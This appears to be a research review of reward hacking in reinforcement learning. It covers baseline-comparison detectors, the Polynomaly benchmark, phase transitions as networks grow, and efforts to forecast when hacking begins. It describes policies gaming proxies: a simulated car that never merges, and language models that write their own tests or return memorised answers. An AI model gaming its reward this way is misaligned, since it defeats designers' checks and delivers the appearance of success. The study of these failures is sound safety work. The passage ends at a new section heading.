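# Detecting when a reinforcement-learning policy departs from a human-verified baseline, and the limits of such detectors

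## Proxy rewards, reward hacking and the verified baseline policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Designers choose the reward to stand for something they want, such as shorter car journeys or healthier patients, but the match is rarely exact. A program can therefore become very good at collecting reward while producing results that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

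One proposed safeguard compares a newly trained program with one that people have already checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. A detector flags the new program if the two behave very differently. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sets out this detection task and introduces a benchmark for it, a fixed set of test cases called Polynomaly.

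### States, actions, policies and returns

The program acts in an environment, which in research is usually a simulator. The environment is always in some state, which on a simulated road consists of the position and speed of every car. The program chooses an action, such as a change of acceleration, and the environment moves to a new state, often partly at random.

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. Many policies receive only part of the state. In the traffic simulator that Pan and colleagues used, the policy receives only the positions and speeds of the cars it controls and of the cars immediately in front of and behind them.

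A rollout is one run of a policy in its environment, from start to finish. Two rollouts of the same policy can differ because both the policy's choice of action and the environment's response can be random. Researchers therefore average over several rollouts to estimate how good a policy is.

The quantity they average is the return, which adds up the rewards along a rollout and gives less weight to later ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, write the return of a policy π under a reward function R as:

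J(π, R) = (1 − γ) × E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over the policy's rollouts. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The factor (1 − γ) only rescales the total, so that if every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return does too.

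The true reward, R, measures what the designers want. Often they cannot observe it, or cannot practically measure it during training, so they train the policy on a proxy reward, which Laidlaw and colleagues write as R̃. For instance, a video site might want to raise its users' well-being but use clicks or viewing time as the reward because well-being is hard to measure. Pan and colleagues cite YouTube as a case in which too much emphasis on viewing time harmed user satisfaction.

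### The highway merge

Pan and colleagues' main example is a simulated highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely accepted approximation of human driving, in which each driver travels as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car ahead. The trained policy controls only the acceleration of a car on the ramp. The designers want short commutes and little acceleration, because accelerating burns fuel. The proxy reward replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars.

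Average speed is a respectable measure of traffic, and there is good precedent for choosing it as a proxy. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the traffic simulator, describes the average velocity of all vehicles as typically important in operations and planning. It also uses average speed to report its main result, that traffic moved at least 40% faster with 5–10% of the vehicles under a learned controller than under human driving alone.

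When Pan and colleagues trained small networks to maximize average speed, they learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger networks learned to keep the car stopped on the ramp. This raised average speed because highway cars greatly outnumber ramp cars and don't need to slow down when no one is merging. But average commute time got much worse because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

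An example with invented numbers shows how average speed can rise while average travel time gets worse. Suppose that 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and that each has 1,100 metres to travel. If the ramp car merges, all 21 cars travel at 22 metres per second and finish in 50 seconds. If the ramp car stops, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second and finish in 44 seconds. The average speed, with the stopped car counted as zero, rises to 23.8 metres per second. But after the ramp car has waited an hour, the average time on the road is 213 seconds, and it keeps growing.

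The asymmetry arises because a stationary car can lower the average speed only by its own small share, whereas its commute time has no upper limit. The two measures look interchangeable in ordinary driving and diverge only when a car does something human drivers hardly ever do. The larger networks were good enough at raising average speed to find that case. Pan and colleagues observed that policies switched abruptly from merging to stopping as networks grew, and they call such a shift a phase transition.

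### Three kinds of misspecification

Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three kinds, and traffic supplies an example of each.

- **Misweighting.** The proxy contains the same considerations as the true reward but gives them the wrong relative importance. If the designers care about both commute time and acceleration, the latter because of carbon emissions, a proxy with too small a penalty on acceleration is misweighted.
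- **Ontological misspecification.** The proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. Congestion could mean long commutes or low speeds, and the merge example swaps one for the other.
- **Scope misspecification.** The proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways, because monitoring every road costs too much, may push congestion onto local streets.

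The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A proxy that omits a consideration could count as misweighting with a weight of zero, yet Pan and colleagues classify a pandemic reward that ignores political cost as ontological. The classification is useful mainly as a reminder that a proxy can fail even when every quantity in it is sensible.

### The four simulators

**Traffic.** The Flow simulator extends SUMO, an established traffic simulator, and mixes cars controlled by a trained policy with cars that follow the human-driver model. Pan and colleagues used the merge network and a bottleneck, where the road narrows from four lanes to two and then to one, with one to four policy-controlled cars and 10 to 20 human-like ones.

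*Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) introduced PandemicSimulator. The simulator moves individual people hour by hour between homes, schools, shops and hospitals, and infection spreads through their contacts. The default community has 1,000 people and a hospital capacity of 10. The policy acts as the government and can raise, lower or keep the current level of restrictions, which has five stages. It receives error-prone test results and hospital numbers instead of the true infection count.

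**Glucose.** This simulator represents a patient with Type 1 diabetes who eats meals and wears a glucose monitor with noisy readings. It builds on a model approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Every five minutes, the policy receives the glucose levels and insulin doses from the last four hours and decides how much insulin to give.

In **Atari Riverraid**, the player flies a plane over a river and scores points by destroying enemies. The policy takes the raw screen image as input and chooses among 18 actions, which combine movement and shooting.

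Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards across these four simulators. They trained policies on each proxy and then scored them on the true reward.

| Simulator | What the designers want | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward drop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Too small a penalty on acceleration | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Same | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes |
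| Traffic | Same | Speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes |
| COVID | Balance of economic, health and political cost | Too small a penalty on harm to health | Misweighting | No |
| COVID | Same | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes |
| Atari | Points, with smooth movement | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
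| Atari | Points | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Glucose | Low expected cost of treatment | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes |

True reward dropped in five cases out of nine, so a faulty proxy does not always lead to a bad policy. The Atari game with a shooting penalty is a good illustration. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and treated the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so the score rose along with the proxy. (Some policies did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without firing.)

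The COVID case shows how easily a designer could write a faulty proxy in good faith. Kompella and colleagues gave the simulated government this reward:

r = −0.4 × max((n − C)/C, 0) − 0.1 × (stage/4)^1.5

where n is the number of people in critical condition, C is the hospital capacity and the stage runs from 0 (open) to 4 (strictest). They added a small penalty for changing the stage too often. With 10 beds and 15 critical patients, the first term comes to −0.2, twice the cost of the strictest lockdown. Kompella and colleagues say openly that their mapping from stages to costs is arbitrary, and that real policy makers would put in real economic figures. The formula has a term for health and a term for the economy, and none for public acceptance. Pan and colleagues' ontological proxy has the same gap. On that proxy, larger networks imposed restrictions early, before hospitals showed clear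 signs of infection, and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Many epidemiologists might applaud. The policy counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues' true reward includes the political cost of restricting people who see no reason for it.

In the glucose simulator, the experimenters even more plainly chose the true reward themselves. Pan and colleagues took the perspective of a cost-conscious patient, using expected cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. They priced an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger network's treatment lowered the risk but cost more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the true reward and a proxy based mainly on the cost of insulin. "True reward" in these experiments therefore means the standard the researchers chose for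 judging the policy, and a detector's answers are right or wrong only relative to that standard.

### The baseline policy

In most real applications, nobody can compute the true reward for a new policy on demand, but people may have an older or simpler policy whose behaviour they know. Pan and colleagues call this the trusted policy, one that humans have verified to have acceptable but not maximal reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use "safe policy" or "base policy" for any policy that performs reasonably, though perhaps far from optimally, and does not reward hack. This report uses "baseline policy" from here on.

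The definition has to allow the baseline to be mediocre, because if it were already optimal there would be no point in training another policy. Human driving is a natural baseline for traffic. Wu and colleagues note that human drivers are known to produce stop-and-go waves under a wide range of conditions. That traffic is acceptable because people live with it, but a good controller should improve on it.

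Pan and colleagues used a small or medium-sized network trained by reinforcement learning as their baseline, because smaller networks in their experiments reached a reasonable true reward without hacking the proxy. For the merge task with average speed as the proxy, the baseline has one hidden layer of four units. In the other tasks, it has two hidden layers, each 16, 64 or 96 units wide.

Using a small network as the baseline requires few resources, but the reasoning behind it depends on information that a real designer would lack. Pan and colleagues knew that their small networks were sound because they could measure the true reward in the simulator. A city without that measurement could not infer that a network was sound from its size alone, and would have to check it in some other way, for example by watching how it drives.

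In the three realistic control simulators taken from the earlier study, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded the behaviour of a controller or strategy already in use and trained a network to imitate it, a technique called behavioural cloning. For traffic, they cloned the Intelligent Driver Model, which also moves the human-like cars. For glucose, they cloned a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that sets the insulin dose from the current error in glucose level, the accumulated past error and the rate of change. The simulator's original designers had tuned its settings. For the pandemic, they cloned a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments had followed, which Kompella and colleagues had earlier used for comparison.

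A cloned baseline has a better claim to human approval, because people have used the original or something close to it. But a clone has learned what to do only in the situations its source encountered, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that a policy learned from human data may take strange actions elsewhere. For example, a clone of ordinary drivers has learned little about what to do when a car has been standing on a ramp for ten minutes. People's approval of the baseline applies to the situations it normally reaches, and a reward-hacking policy may well reach different ones.

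Their remaining control environment is a toy grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The true reward depends on how many plants the robot has watered, but the proxy also rewards it for standing under a sprinkler, where every tomato appears wet. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the baseline policy here on the true reward, then made it act at random 10% of the time to leave room for improvement. Nobody could do this outside an experiment, because the true reward would be unavailable, but it provides a baseline of known quality for testing a method.

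### Reward hacking relative to a baseline

The highway merge is reward hacking by anyone's account, but many cases are less clear. A policy trained on an imperfect proxy will nearly always get less true reward than a policy trained on the true reward, and it would be odd to call every such shortfall hacking. Some line has to separate an imperfect policy from a hacking one, and Laidlaw and colleagues draw it at the baseline. In their Definition 4.2, reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than the baseline:

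J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

They call the proxy hackable if a policy that is optimal for it falls below the baseline in this way. A designer whose new policy falls below the baseline would have done better to keep the old one.

The definition applies only when the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the baseline policy visits. This excludes proxies that were poor measures of the true reward from the start. For example, a reward for honking the horn would also produce bad driving, but it is not a plausible measure of traffic flow.

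The correlation depends heavily on whose behaviour supplies the data. Laidlaw and colleagues found that speed and commute time agree over the states and actions of their human-like baseline. Pan and colleagues had earlier computed the correlation over rollouts of their own reinforcement-learning policies, and it was negative in only one of the cases they tested, the merge task with average speed as the proxy. The two studies also used different units, single state-action pairs in one and whole rollouts in the other, so their results do not contradict each other. They fit Laidlaw and colleagues' general explanation of reward hacking, which is that the proxy tracks the true reward over the states and actions the baseline visits, but the optimized policy moves to others where it no longer does.

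To test the definition, Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on each proxy without anything to keep them near the baseline. The figures below are medians over five training runs. Higher values are better, so negative values are better when they are closer to zero. The four environments use unrelated scales, so values can't be compared between them.

| Environment | Baseline policy | True reward of baseline | After training on the proxy | After training on the true reward |
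|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Clone of the human-driver model | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | Clone of hand-written and government strategies | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | Clone of a tuned insulin controller | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | Policy trained on true reward, 10% random actions | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In all four environments, the policy trained on the proxy ended up well below the baseline, so the definition picks out the cases that people had already intuitively called reward hacking. The last column shows that none of the baselines was close to the best that training could reach. In traffic, the possible gain over the baseline was about 1,350 points, while the loss from hacking was about 55,000. With so much more to lose than to gain, a designer might reasonably accept a fair number of false alarms.

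A drawback of defining reward hacking relative to a baseline is that the verdict depends on the baseline as well as on the policy. A policy that heavily exploits the proxy could still outperform a poor baseline, and Definition 4.2 would not count that as reward hacking. If the baseline is excellent, a policy could fall short of it just by being slightly clumsy, without exploiting the proxy at all. The definition is best read as a test of whether to replace the old policy with the new one.

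### The detection task

Definition 4.2 cannot serve as a test by itself, because both sides of the inequality contain the true reward. Pan and colleagues point out that in applications such as traffic control or pandemic response, people may observe the true reward only occasionally or never. Their detection task therefore withholds it. The detector gets the baseline policy and an unknown policy, and must label the unknown policy acceptable or problematic. It may run the unknown policy in the simulator and compare its choices with the baseline's. The detector is meant to catch a policy whose true reward has begun to fall, and seldom flag a harmless one.

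Scoring the detector's answers requires the true reward. For Polynomaly, Pan and colleagues trained policies of many sizes in the traffic and COVID simulators and estimated each policy's true reward by averaging over 5 rollouts in traffic and 32 in COVID. One of the three researchers then labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies. The benchmark leaves out the ambiguous policies, which makes the task somewhat easier than in real use, where borderline policies also occur. The labels also follow a different rule from Definition 4.2, which Laidlaw and colleagues published later, because they depend on how a policy did compared with the other policies, not on whether it fell below the baseline.

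## Whether extrapolating trends gives enough warning of reward hacking

A designer who rarely sees the true reward might still hope to notice trouble early. If policies got gradually worse as networks grew, results from small networks would show the decline, and the designer could stop before it became serious. Pan and colleagues argue that this is not a safe plan, and their case for building detectors depends on the argument. It runs as follows:

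1. In applications such as traffic control, people observe the true reward only occasionally or never.
2. The proxy reward, which they do observe, keeps rising as policies become more capable.
3. At some level of capability there may be a phase transition, with a sharp fall in the true reward.
4. Policies below that level give little warning of the fall.
5. Extrapolating trends is therefore not enough on its own to ensure safety.

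Pan and colleagues support research that forecasts the abilities of future systems from those of past ones, and object only to using it without other methods. They recommend adding interpretability research, which examines the inside of a network, so that people can identify a new behaviour before it dominates.

"Trend" can also refer to the proxy reward, the true reward or capability. A designer can extrapolate the proxy reward because it is available throughout training. Extrapolating the true reward requires somebody to measure it at least part of the time, and extrapolating capability requires separate tests, such as how long a task a system can complete. Pan and colleagues' experiments track the two rewards, while the forecasting papers they cite are about capability. The experiments therefore can't show that capability forecasts are inaccurate, but they can show that even an accurate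 forecast leaves out what a more capable policy will do with a faulty reward.

### The experiments with optimization power

Pan and colleagues use "optimization power" for the range of policies that training can effectively search. It depends on the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations. Their main experiments varied the size of two networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward, by changing the width and depth of both together. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

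Five of the nine proxies lowered true reward, and four of those five produced phase transitions. Three of the transitions were in traffic and one was in the pandemic simulator, where the proxy left out political cost. In the glucose simulator, true reward declined without a sudden change in behaviour. Reward hacking is therefore not always abrupt, and a designer who could see the true cost of the insulin treatment might well have extrapolated the decline.

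At a phase transition, the proxy reward rose rapidly while the true reward fell rapidly. The proxy's rise came with the change in behaviour instead of before it, and most people watching only the proxy would have taken it for a success.

Larger networks are not always more capable, so Pan and colleagues also varied the other three components of optimization power, each in one environment.

| What they increased | Environment | Proxy reward | True reward |
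|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training steps | Atari Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of the car's acceleration | Traffic | Stayed roughly constant | Fell |
| Rate of random testing for infection | Pandemic | Stayed similar | Fell slightly |

In the traffic check, each acceleration was rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, and the step was then made smaller. In the pandemic check, more testing gave the policy a more accurate picture of the outbreak.

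In two of the three checks, the proxy reward stayed about level, so the claim that it keeps rising with capability is too strong. However, a level proxy reward gives no more warning than a rising one. In the Atari check, the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, which had done no harm when only the size of the network varied but caused harm when training was longer. Whether a proxy counts as safe can therefore depend on which kind of optimization power the experimenter increases.

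Pan and colleagues wrote the nine proxies themselves, so four out of nine is not an estimate of how often phase transitions occur in practice. All four came from two simulators. The researchers identified the transitions from plots of reward and behaviour, without setting a numerical threshold for how steep a drop had to be to count.

Evidence of this kind comes from simulators and puzzles because the true reward has to be known. According to *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduces an arithmetic game for studying reward hacking in language models, such research needs a task where the proxy and the true reward can diverge but the true reward is still easy to compute exactly. Pan and colleagues' argument starts from the premise that nobody can compute the true reward, so experimenters can test its later steps only on tasks where that premise is false.

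Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable language models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways. This supports the idea that capability changes the kind of hack, but sophistication does not measure how much true reward a hack destroys or how suddenly it does so.

### Correlation between the two rewards

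Pan and colleagues checked whether the true reward fell because the proxies were poor measures from the start. For a given network size, they compared two checkpoints, or saved copies, of the policy. One came from the first 1% of training, and the other reached the highest proxy reward. They ran 30 rollouts of each and computed the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, between proxy and true reward.

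Apart from the negative value for average speed in the highway merge, the correlations were positive, even where training led to reward hacking. They were lower for the trained checkpoint than for the early one, but still high.

The proxy and true rewards can stay highly correlated while the true reward falls, because the correlation is measured across rollouts of the same policy and the fall occurs as training changes the policy. On a simulated road, a rollout in which the cars happen to be well spaced will probably have both higher speeds and shorter commutes under almost any policy. A new policy may have a higher average proxy reward and a lower average true reward than the old one, while its rollouts with well-spaced cars still score better on both than its other rollouts.

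Pairs of rewards that correlated very highly showed no hacking, and negatively correlated pairs showed the most, but a moderately positive correlation was little help in predicting hacking. Samples from early in training, when a designer would most want a prediction, gave higher correlations and so made hacking look less likely. Computing the correlation also requires the true reward for every rollout in the sample.

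### Are the sudden drops an artefact of measurement?

Researchers have debated sudden changes mostly in language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is therefore not enough to predict such an ability.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model with N parameters gets each digit of an answer right with probability

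p(N) = exp(−(c/N)^k)

where c and k are positive constants. This probability rises smoothly with N. If the test gives credit only when all L digits are right, and errors are independent, accuracy is about p(N)^L. If the test instead counts wrong digits, the expected count is L × (1 − p(N)).

If a model has probability p of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, independently of the others, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts its accuracy on the whole answer from 3% to 17%. Raising p to 0.9 lifts accuracy to 59%. Over the same two steps, the expected number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The model improves steadily, and the improvement looks abrupt only because the score requires every digit to be right.

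Schaeffer and colleagues give two further causes. One is a test set that is too small. A model with p at 0.3 answers a five-digit question correctly about once in 400 attempts, so it would probably score zero on 100 questions and appear to have no ability. The other is too few large models, which leaves gaps in the curve where the change happens.

The evidence for this argument is good. On multiplication and addition with the GPT-3 family, the jumps disappeared when scoring counted wrong digits instead of fully correct answers, and larger test sets showed that even the small models performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier annotator had marked as emergent appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give full credit or none.

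The scoring explanation fits Pan and colleagues' results poorly. Their true reward in traffic depends on commute time and acceleration, averaged over rollouts, with no pass/fail threshold. If slightly larger networks stopped the ramp car in 10% of rollouts, and still larger ones in 20%, the average would fall in proportion. The claim about phase transitions comes from the rewards and from watching what the cars did, not from the Polynomaly labels that divide policies into acceptable and problematic.

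Sparse sampling is a more serious worry. The Polynomaly collection contains 10 to 23 policies per task, so a decline between two neighbouring policy sizes will look like a cliff when plotted. Chance differences between training runs make this worse. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes jumps that persist under continuous scoring as a split between training runs, where some runs acquire an ability and others don't, while the average over many runs changes gradually. If traffic policies behave like this, the share of runs that end in hacking could rise smoothly with size, and a designer with enough runs could extrapolate it.

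That would weaken the scientific claim more than the practical one. A designer who trains one policy at each size, with large steps between sizes, faces the same gaps in the data as the experimenters did. Some jumps also come from the task instead of the score. A car that waits slightly too long for a gap in traffic may never merge, and its passengers are delayed whatever metric is used. Some other quantity, such as how far the car slows as it approaches the highway, might have changed smoothly beforehand. But someone would have to know to track that quantity before the failure occurred, and it is a less obvious choice than counting wrong digits in arithmetic.

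Later studies of language models have found jumps that remain even when performance is scored on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined results on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval, at intermediate stages of training. Once the training loss, which measures error in predicting text, fell below a certain level, accuracy improved sharply, as did two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the right answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

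*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It treats as unresolved which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. That seems a fair summary of this part of the dispute. These language-model results make sudden drops in true reward more plausible, but they don't confirm the ones in traffic because none of them is about reward hacking.

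Measurements of misbehaviour have the same weakness as measurements of ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the single misbehaviour rate usually reported depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of prompts, and that a low rate can hide large shifts in particular behaviours. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts hacking as started only when there is both a gap between proxy and clean reward and visible shortcut behaviour. It applies 12 pairs of thresholds and uses the most common start date. This is a sensible precaution, but the need for it suggests that whether hacking looks sudden depends partly on the thresholds chosen.

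### Smooth decline in reward-model experiments

The best evidence that true reward can follow a predictable curve comes from language models trained with a reward model, a network that scores responses. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a policy optimizes such a score too hard. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the fixed model's choices, and then optimized policies against these proxies.

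They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under the new policy than under the old one. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where R is the gain over the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy reward model. Another method, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, followed d × (α − βd).

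Both curves rise and then fall. In the reinforcement-learning formula, the gain peaks where d equals exp(α/β − 1). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the gain peaks at about 1.8, where d is about 4.5 and the divergence is about 20. The gain falls back to zero at a divergence of about 148. A designer who knew the two constants could choose a stopping point well before the decline.

Gao and colleagues tested this kind of prediction properly for the method that keeps the best of n responses. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a divergence of about 6), and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10). They also found that the constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model.

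*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula, so its exact form may matter less than the general rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

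These results count against any general claim that true reward falls without warning. But they don't help a designer who sees only the proxy, because fitting the curve requires gold scores. Gao and colleagues also tried to model the proxy scores but could not find a satisfactory fit.

Gao and colleagues' results also differ from Pan and colleagues' on the role of policy size. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and expected the larger one to exploit the proxy sooner. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one's, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. They acknowledge that two sizes are very few. The settings also differ, because a smooth curve in distance describes one policy as it moves away from its start, whereas Pan and colleagues' main plots compare separately trained policies of different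 sizes. Pan and colleagues did follow one Atari policy through training, and it showed the familiar rise and fall.

The two studies also differ in the source of the proxy's error. Gao and colleagues trained their proxy to imitate the gold reward, and its errors were spread over many kinds of response. Pan and colleagues wrote one specific fault into each proxy by hand, and a policy either finds a way to exploit such a fault or doesn't. This may explain why Gao's curves are smooth and Pan's have sudden drops, although nobody has tested the explanation by putting both kinds of fault in the same environment.

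Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating their trends. They did not expect their models to be powerful enough to manipulate the proxy actively, and they suggest that such manipulation might come with phase changes that break the trends. They also note that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

### When a capability trend is too slow

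Capability forecasts can fail more simply, when capabilities grow faster than the trend predicted. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

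The change in the estimate roughly doubles the annual growth factor, from about 2.8 (doubling every 8 months) to about 5.9 (doubling every 4.7 months). No single model was responsible for the February estimate, which stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. The trend was a reasonable summary of the models that existed at the time, but the next models did not follow it.

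AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a faster trend. Its tests are also too easy to measure these models well. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, because success rates become too high to calculate a time horizon without the limit.

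The models did more of what the cyber tests measure, sooner than the fitted curve implied. This was not a phase transition. The results don't show behaviour changing in kind, no true reward fell, and a steeper curve may yet fit all the points. But if reward hacking does begin at some level of capability, a designer who relies on a slow trend will expect models to reach that level later than they do.

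### Forecasting the change itself

Since 2025, several groups have tried to predict when behaviour will change during training. Their results bear most directly on Pan and colleagues' claim that such changes come with little warning.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models to solve programming problems under a reward with a deliberate loophole. In one version, a model could write the test its own code had to pass. In another, it could write code that returned the expected answers to the visible examples without solving the general problem. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack.

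How often a model hacked before reinforcement learning began did not reliably predict when onset would occur. Some models that started with more hacking took longer to reach onset, and the same starting model reached it at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. Onset time also varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

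SimHack, a forecasting program by Deng and colleagues, tracks the probabilities that a model will solve each programming problem, hack it or do something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of attempts and updates the probabilities for all the problems, using effects it has learned from real training runs. Deng and colleagues fitted it on ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to forecast eight new training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. Its error on the median onset of hacking was 11.3%. An estimate from five real runs of the same set-up had an error of 23.5%, presumably because the onset varies widely between runs and five is a small sample.

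The forecasts were useful for delaying reward hacking. Deng and colleagues used them to choose four orderings of the problems, which delayed its onset in real training by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings. An easy-to-hard ordering, which many developers use, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives.

A sudden takeover by reward hacking can be predictable, even for a model larger than any in the reference data. But SimHack requires earlier runs in the same environment and a label for each attempt. The labels depend on hidden tests that check whether the code really works, so someone must already have what Pan and colleagues call the true reward.

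A low rate of hacking midway through training does not show that hacking will stay rare. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that returned to hacking after a period of solving programming problems legitimately, so extrapolating from that period would have led to the wrong conclusion. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, the legitimate period became shorter and hacking returned sooner. EleutherAI, a research group, has proposed a way to measure hacks too rare to appear in ordinary samples. The method gives the model the opening of a line of reasoning that leads to the exploit, records how often the model completes the hack, and weights the result by how likely the model was to begin that way. One aim is to learn whether changes in this estimate predict later hacking.

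Signs inside the network may give earlier warning than behaviour does. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings apart from the random seed. Each model abruptly learned to continue a repeated sequence by copying what had followed earlier. Researchers already knew that a component that attends to the previous token forms before this ability. The time when this component formed predicted when the ability would appear in each run, typically 975 steps ahead. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning. Small early improvements in copying gave no information about timing.

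Howe also tried to make the method fail, using an artificial language in which the previous token was useful for other reasons. The component formed in all ten models that could never learn the ability, and each one set off a false alarm. Requiring an early behavioural sign at the same time removed the false alarms. The result is encouraging, but it applies only to small models and to an ability whose precursor researchers had already identified.

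Attempts to do the same for misbehaviour have gone less well. Most concern emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow or apparently harmless data makes a language model misbehave much more broadly. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Arnold and Lörch that the size of the training gradient peaks well before behaviour changes, and so could serve as a warning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no reproducible internal transition that consistently predicted the onset of misalignment. Changes in gradients and internal representations appeared occasionally, but often did not coincide with changes in behaviour.

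*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports results for its monitor on 36 training runs that were not used to fit it. The monitor detected danger well, since its alarm went off in all 24 runs that crossed the danger level and in none of the 12 that stayed harmless. But it was poor at forecasting danger, as the alarm came before the crossing in only four runs, at the crossing in 16 and after it in four, with a median lead of zero steps.

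*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict misalignment from the training data and the model before training starts. Its system did significantly better than chance, though leading language models were not naturally good at the task. Such forecasts are still far from reliable enough for a designer to use them to approve a training run.

Pan and colleagues' claim of little warning is therefore too general. People can sometimes predict when a hack will take over if they can recognize it and have watched it develop in similar runs. The claim is much stronger for a hack that nobody has yet described, because SimHack and Howe's method both start from a change that researchers have already seen and defined. The consequences of a hack may also spread beyond the behaviour under study. Anthropic found that models that learned to hack coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, and Golechha,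 Black and Bloom, of AISI, reproduced the experimental pipeline. Comparing a policy with a baseline is attractive because the designer doesn't have to describe the hack in advance and needs only a baseline policy whose behaviour is already acceptable.

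## Comparing two policies action by action

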